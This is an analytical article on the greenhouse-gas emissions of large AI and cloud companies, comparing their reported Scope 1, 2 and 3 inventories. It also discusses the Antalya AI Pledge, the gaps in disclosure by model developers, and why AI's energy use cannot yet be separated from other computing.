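On 16 November 2026, Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union launched the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge, a voluntary pledge for countries and companies, at COP31, the United Nations climate conference that Turkey hosted in Antalya. *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) reports that the pledge calls for data centres to use clean power and efficient energy and water systems. The pledge also calls for signatories to assess and share data centres' environmental impacts and to support AI as a climate solution.

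Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said at the launch that "claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now". But the pledge covers both AI's potential savings and its footprint, and a company could sign it, promote the savings and disclose little about the footprint.

A study published by Harvard researchers the same day shows why outsiders want more disclosure. They estimated that 403 of the largest US data centres used 82 TWh of electricity in the year to April 2025 and caused 25.7 million tonnes of CO2 emissions, two to three times what earlier studies had found. They had to rely partly on modelling, which several outside experts considered reasonable because companies reveal so little about their power use. The figures cover all the data centres' work, not only AI.

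The pledge is about data centres, so the companies that run them would mainly be responsible for measuring. A developer that rents its servers could sign and leave the reporting to its cloud provider. The public would learn about that developer's models only if the provider divided its figures by customer, which isn't part of the pledge as Borenstein and McDermott describe it.

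## What AI companies report and how far it can be checked

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta run many of the data centres that train and serve AI models, and each publishes a yearly emissions inventory that includes Scope 3. The best-known independent developers, which rent much of their computing, have published very little about their emissions.

### The largest inventories

The table gives the latest figures for three of the companies, in millions of tonnes of CO2e. Google's figures come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* for its parent company, Alphabet, and Microsoft's come from its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026*. Most of Amazon's come from its 2025 sustainability report, but its location-based Scope 2 figure comes from a footnote to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* for Amazon.

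| | Google (Alphabet), 2025 | Microsoft, year to June 2025 | Amazon, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 15.37 |
| Scope 2, location-based | 15.15 | 12.03 | 21.82 |
| Scope 2, market-based | 2.82 | 2.71 | 3.74 |
| Scope 3 | 15.95 | 18.24 | 61.74 |
| Capital goods, within Scope 3 | 8.98 at most | 9.04 | 16.96 |

Google's capital goods figure is an upper limit because, for business confidentiality, the company combines it with emissions from the use of sold products. Amazon's Scope 1 emissions are far larger than the other companies' because it runs delivery vans, lorries and aircraft. According to Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge*, Amazon doesn't publish separate emissions for Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, so outsiders can't distinguish the emissions of its data centres from those of its shops and warehouses.

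*Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that Meta's total emissions for 2025 were 11.9 million tonnes after certificates and other contracts, and 21.7 million by the location-based method. Certificates nearly eliminate the emissions Meta reports from electricity. Its *Independent Accountants Review Report* gives 2024 Scope 2 emissions of 5,967,348 tonnes by the location-based method and 1,358 tonnes by the market-based method. Clancy writes that emissions from Meta's electricity rose by almost 38 percent in 2025, which would bring the location-based figure to about 8.2 million tonnes.

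Certificates and contracts lower the Scope 2 figures of Google, Microsoft and Amazon by about four fifths, but the effect varies by region. They reduce Google's location-based figure by 93 percent in North America but only 16 percent in Asia-Pacific. Microsoft's falls by nearly 100 percent in North America and about a third in Asia. This variation partly explains how Google can report procuring 100 percent renewable electricity and still have Scope 2 emissions of 2.8 million tonnes. Google calculates that percentage by comparing worldwide totals, and it counts the renewable electricity already in local grids.

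### How the method changes the ranking

Adding Scopes 1 and 3 to each of the two Scope 2 figures gives the totals below, in millions of tonnes. Meta's totals are the ones the company reported.

| Company | Market-based total | Rank | Location-based total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.9 | 1 | 98.9 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 21.1 | 2 | 30.4 | 3 |
| Google | 18.8 | 3 | 31.2 | 2 |
| Meta | 11.9 | 4 | 21.7 | 4 |

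Microsoft's reported emissions are higher than Google's by the market-based method but lower by the location-based method. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its figures are half a year older than Google's. Its location-based total grew by 15 percent in the latest year. Another half-year of growth at that rate would bring the total to nearly 33 million tonnes and put Microsoft above Google by both methods.

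The companies also apply the market-based method differently. For American electricity not covered by certificates, Amazon uses a residual mix that excludes some of the renewable power other customers have claimed. Google uses residual factors only in Europe because it doesn't consider any of those available elsewhere comprehensive, and it acknowledges that this may cause double counting. Meta's location-based and market-based totals differ by 9.8 million tonnes, which is more than its electricity seems to account for, so the company probably also uses contracts to reduce its reported Scope 3 emissions.

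### What has driven the growth

Microsoft's emissions have risen since its base year, the 2020 financial year, by 62 percent under the market-based method and 80 percent under the location-based method. In the latest year, market-based emissions rose faster, by 27 percent compared with 15 percent for location-based emissions, mainly because Microsoft changed what it buys. ESG Today's *Microsoft's Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals* reports that the company paused its use of unbundled certificates, which are bought separately from electricity, to favour investments that add new power to grids.

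As a result, Scope 2 rose from nearly 2 percent of Microsoft's emissions to 13 percent, according to the company's *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026). If market-based Scope 2 had stayed at the previous year's level, total reported emissions would have risen by only 12 percent. More than half of the reported increase therefore came from a purchasing decision that left the emissions of existing power stations largely unchanged. Microsoft's higher figures are now a better guide to its electricity use.

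Microsoft's headline 25 percent is a third figure, calculated under the company's own criteria, which subtract fuel certificates and some renewable electricity from Scope 3. Google's headline rise of 18 percent also uses a company definition. ESG Dive, a trade news site, reports that this definition leaves out some of Alphabet's purchases, including certain food, and subtracts certificates that cover part of its suppliers' electricity.

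Amazon's emissions have risen by 58 percent since 2019, from 51.2 to 80.9 million tonnes, but this comparison is rough because the company recalculated only the years from 2022 with its current method. Emissions have risen by 24 percent since 2022. Amazon prefers to cite emissions per dollar of revenue, which have fallen by 38 percent since 2019 but rose by 3 percent in 2025. Meta's Scope 3 emissions have more than doubled since 2021.

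Much of the recent growth in emissions comes from buildings and servers, whose emissions a company counts in full in the year of purchase. Capital goods emissions rose by 58 percent at Meta in 2025, 43 percent at Amazon and 44 percent at Microsoft in its latest financial year. They now make up 43 percent of Microsoft's market-based total. At Amazon they make up 21 percent of the total and accounted for 45 percent of the year's increase, though the category also includes warehouses.

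The figures for capital goods are also among the hardest to verify. Google uses supplier data for only about 7 percent of these emissions and estimates the rest from life-cycle models, average data and spending. Ernst & Young gave Google and Amazon limited assurance, and Deloitte did a similar review for Microsoft. These reviews check whether a company followed its stated method, but Ernst & Young warns that different acceptable techniques can produce materially different results. The true emissions could therefore still be well above or below the published figure.

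### Targets under pressure

In Meta's 2026 sustainability report, published on 19 November, two executives wrote that the company was "re-evaluating" its timelines, including its goal of net-zero emissions across the value chain in 2030. They blamed the pace of AI expansion, delays in connecting clean power to the grid and the slow development of low-carbon building materials. They gave no date for a decision. Meta is the first of the four to say publicly that it may change its deadline.

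Clancy considers Meta far behind on all its climate pledges. That is clearly true of Scope 3 emissions, which the company promised to keep at or below their 2021 level, but less clear of its target to cut Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42 percent. Market-based Scope 2 emissions were close to zero in 2024, so Meta could easily meet that target if it uses the market-based method, even while its data centres use far more power. Meta gives the end of 2031 as the deadline for both targets on its website, whereas Clancy gives 2030.

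New gas plants could raise Meta's emissions much further. The utility Entergy plans to build seven gas-fired units in Louisiana, with a total capacity of more than 5,200 megawatts, to serve Meta's data centres, according to *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026). If the units ran at 60 percent of capacity and emitted 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, they would add about 11 million tonnes a year, half of Meta's present location-based total. Because a utility would run them, their emissions would count under Meta's Scope 2, and Meta could use certificates to remove most of them from its market-based figure.

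The other three companies have kept their long-term goals. Microsoft still aims to be carbon negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon than it emits. Google cut its Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions by 2 percent in 2025 while using 37 percent more electricity, but the company says its 2030 climate goals are getting harder to reach, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"*. Amazon aims to reach net zero by 2040, a decade later. Its sustainability chief said that emissions would keep rising for years because of data centres (McDonnell, 2026, *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says*).

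### A forecast for 2026

Bricola Group, a startup founded by a former Amazon economist, expects the emissions of Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to rise by 57 percent in 2026. *Hyperscaler emissions expected to jump 60 percent in 2026* (Giles, 2026) reports a forecast total of 215 million tonnes before certificates. After certificates, the forecast is 140 million tonnes, up from 87 million in 2025.

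Bricola compared each company's past capital spending with its past emissions, then used that relationship to estimate emissions from confirmed spending or the company's latest guidance. This method gives earlier estimates because companies publish their spending five to nine months before their emissions. It also suits capital goods, since the spending and the emissions from manufacturing fall in roughly the same year.

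The forecast is weaker for electricity, because a company starts to use it only when a new data centre opens. If chips become more expensive, spending rises without any more hardware, and the model will overestimate emissions. Amazon doesn't publish emissions for Amazon Web Services, so Bricola must have estimated the past emissions on which it bases that forecast. This is also the first use of the method, and the companies' reports in 2027 will be its first real test. Until then, the direction of the forecast deserves more confidence than the figure of 57 percent.

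### What the model developers disclose

Raimonde and Maxwell (2026) found in *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published no emissions figures, net-zero pledges or sustainability reports. The public also had no such information about the models of xAI, now part of SpaceX. Raimonde and Maxwell attribute the lack of disclosure partly to investors, many of whom have stopped asking about climate, and partly to the retreat of American regulators.

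California's 10 November deadline should have produced the first figures. Marketplace's *California wants receipts on AI's impact on climate change* (2026) reported afterwards that the requirement covered the big AI companies, but it didn't describe what OpenAI or Anthropic had filed. Under the state's draft rules, any first filings could contain very little information.

California can currently enforce reporting only for Scopes 1 and 2, so even a complete filing would include little of the emissions of a developer that rents its computing. Anthropic leases capacity at SpaceX's gas-powered data centre in Memphis, according to *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* (Joshi, 2026). If Anthropic buys that computing as a service, its share of the emissions falls in Scope 3, which it does not have to report.

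According to Joshi, Anthropic's share-offering documents discuss energy mainly as a business risk. They mention volatile fossil fuel prices, competition for gas, the high cost of renewables, and the physical effects of climate change, which may raise operating costs. Joshi cites no emissions figure from the documents and states that the company has never disclosed any energy or emissions data. He is a sharp critic of Anthropic, so his summary may not be balanced, but others could easily point to a published emissions figure if one existed.

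Anthropic's Scope 1 figure may soon become more informative. Joshi reports that the company agreed in November to buy 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, which he expects to emit about 6 million tonnes a year. His estimate assumes they run at full power all year and emit 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, so actual emissions would probably be lower. If Anthropic operates the generators itself, their emissions will fall in Scope 1, and California's law will require the company to publish them.

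### Why there is no line for AI

Readers cannot work out how much AI emits from any of the four large companies' totals. Eric Masanet, who studies data centres at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that there is "no line item for AI" in most or any of the industry's reports. The immediate reason is that the scopes classify emissions by source and ownership. Electricity goes in Scope 2 whether a server runs a chatbot or streams a film, and a new building goes in capital goods whatever the company uses it for.

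A company that wanted to report AI separately would first have to define it. It could count all the electricity its accelerators use, which is fairly easy to meter, but that would include systems that rank adverts or recommend videos and leave out the ordinary processors, storage and networks that support a chatbot. Amazon writes that it has used AI and machine learning for over 25 years, so a broad definition would cover much more than generative models. The company would also need a rule for dividing shared buildings and spare machines between AI and other uses.

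The problems of attributing emissions to AI are manageable, because companies already divide shared costs among their products and Google has measured the energy use of each model behind its Gemini app. Commercial secrecy is a greater obstacle, since nobody requires companies to disclose the resulting figure. Google's decision to merge two Scope 3 categories suggests that companies are cautious even about much less revealing numbers.

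### Checking the totals from above

Outside researchers can start their estimates from data centres instead of company reports. The Harvard study released at COP31 estimated that 403 large US sites use 82 TWh of electricity and account for 25.7 million tonnes of CO2 a year, or about 23 megawatts per site and 0.31 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. Dividing location-based emissions by energy use gives about 0.34 kg per kilowatt-hour for Google and 0.32 kg for Microsoft worldwide, so the study's emission factor looks plausible.

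The study's total is well above earlier estimates, but company figures suggest it is not too high. Google and Microsoft alone report 17.9 million tonnes of location-based Scope 2 emissions in North America. Meta had another 6 million worldwide in 2024, and Amazon reports 21.8 million worldwide, including its warehouses. If even a third of Amazon's figure comes from American data centres, the four companies' emissions roughly match or exceed the study's total, without counting other companies' data centres.

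This comparison is only a rough check. The periods differ, North America includes Canada, and the companies' figures cover offices and sites that may not be among the 403. The comparison also can't test the study's modelling of individual sites. Errors there would matter to anyone using the study to judge a particular company, even if they had little effect on the national total.

The IEA's *Energy and AI* estimates that data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2024 and attributes 180 million tonnes of CO2 to that use. The four companies' location-based Scope 2 figures add up to about 57 million tonnes, a little under a third of that amount. The report's projections for 2035 range from roughly 700 to 1,700 TWh, so future demand is very uncertain.

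### Why requests do not add up to the totals

The opposite approach multiplies the energy of one request by the number of requests. A service that answered 2.5 billion queries a day at OpenAI's figure of 0.34 watt-hours each would use 0.31 TWh a year, less than 1 percent of the 37 TWh of electricity that Microsoft used in its latest financial year. People would have to send about 500 billion median Gemini prompts a day, or about 60 per person on Earth, to account for all of Google's 44 TWh of energy.

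The calculation covers only part of AI's electricity use, so a low result does not mean that AI uses little. It leaves out training, experiments, agents and the AI features inside search engines and office software. It is also based on typical queries, although a small share of demanding ones may use most of the energy. The rest of the companies' electricity runs ordinary cloud services, video and much else, and no published figure separates these uses.

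Counting tokens instead of queries improves outside estimates of energy use only slightly. At GPT-5-Codex's early rate of 1.9 trillion tokens a day, Llopis-Garcia's energy-per-token factors give about 0.05 TWh a year if the model is mid-sized and about 0.18 TWh if it is one of the largest, and outsiders don't know its size. For most other models, even the token count is unavailable.

The same electricity can also be hard to locate. Amazon names both Anthropic and OpenAI as customers of its data centres, and Anthropic also uses SpaceX's, so a correct estimate for all of Claude's users could not be compared with any single operator's total.

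A proper reconciliation would take one operator and one year, and fill in this equation:

metered electricity = sum over all models of (tokens × electricity per token) + training and experiments + other computing + unexplained remainder

The operator would need the whole-site electricity per token, which customers also need, and token counts for every model, including use by free users and its own staff. An auditor could then judge the per-token figures by how much electricity they leave unaccounted for.

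Operators would need to meter accelerators separately, because subtracting large, uncertain numbers from a building's electricity bill is a poor way to find how much energy AI uses. For example, an operator that uses 10 TWh and attributes 6 TWh to ordinary cloud work and 2.5 TWh to training would estimate 1.5 TWh for inference. If the cloud work actually used 5.4 TWh, 10 percent less than estimated, then inference used 2.1 TWh, 40 percent more than estimated.

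To convert electricity use into emissions, the operator would also have to record where each model ran and apply the same location-based emission factors to both sides of the equation. Google is probably closest to being able to do this, because it designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and already records energy and prompts for each Gemini model. It could start by publishing the total electricity use and number of prompts for the Gemini app alone over a year.
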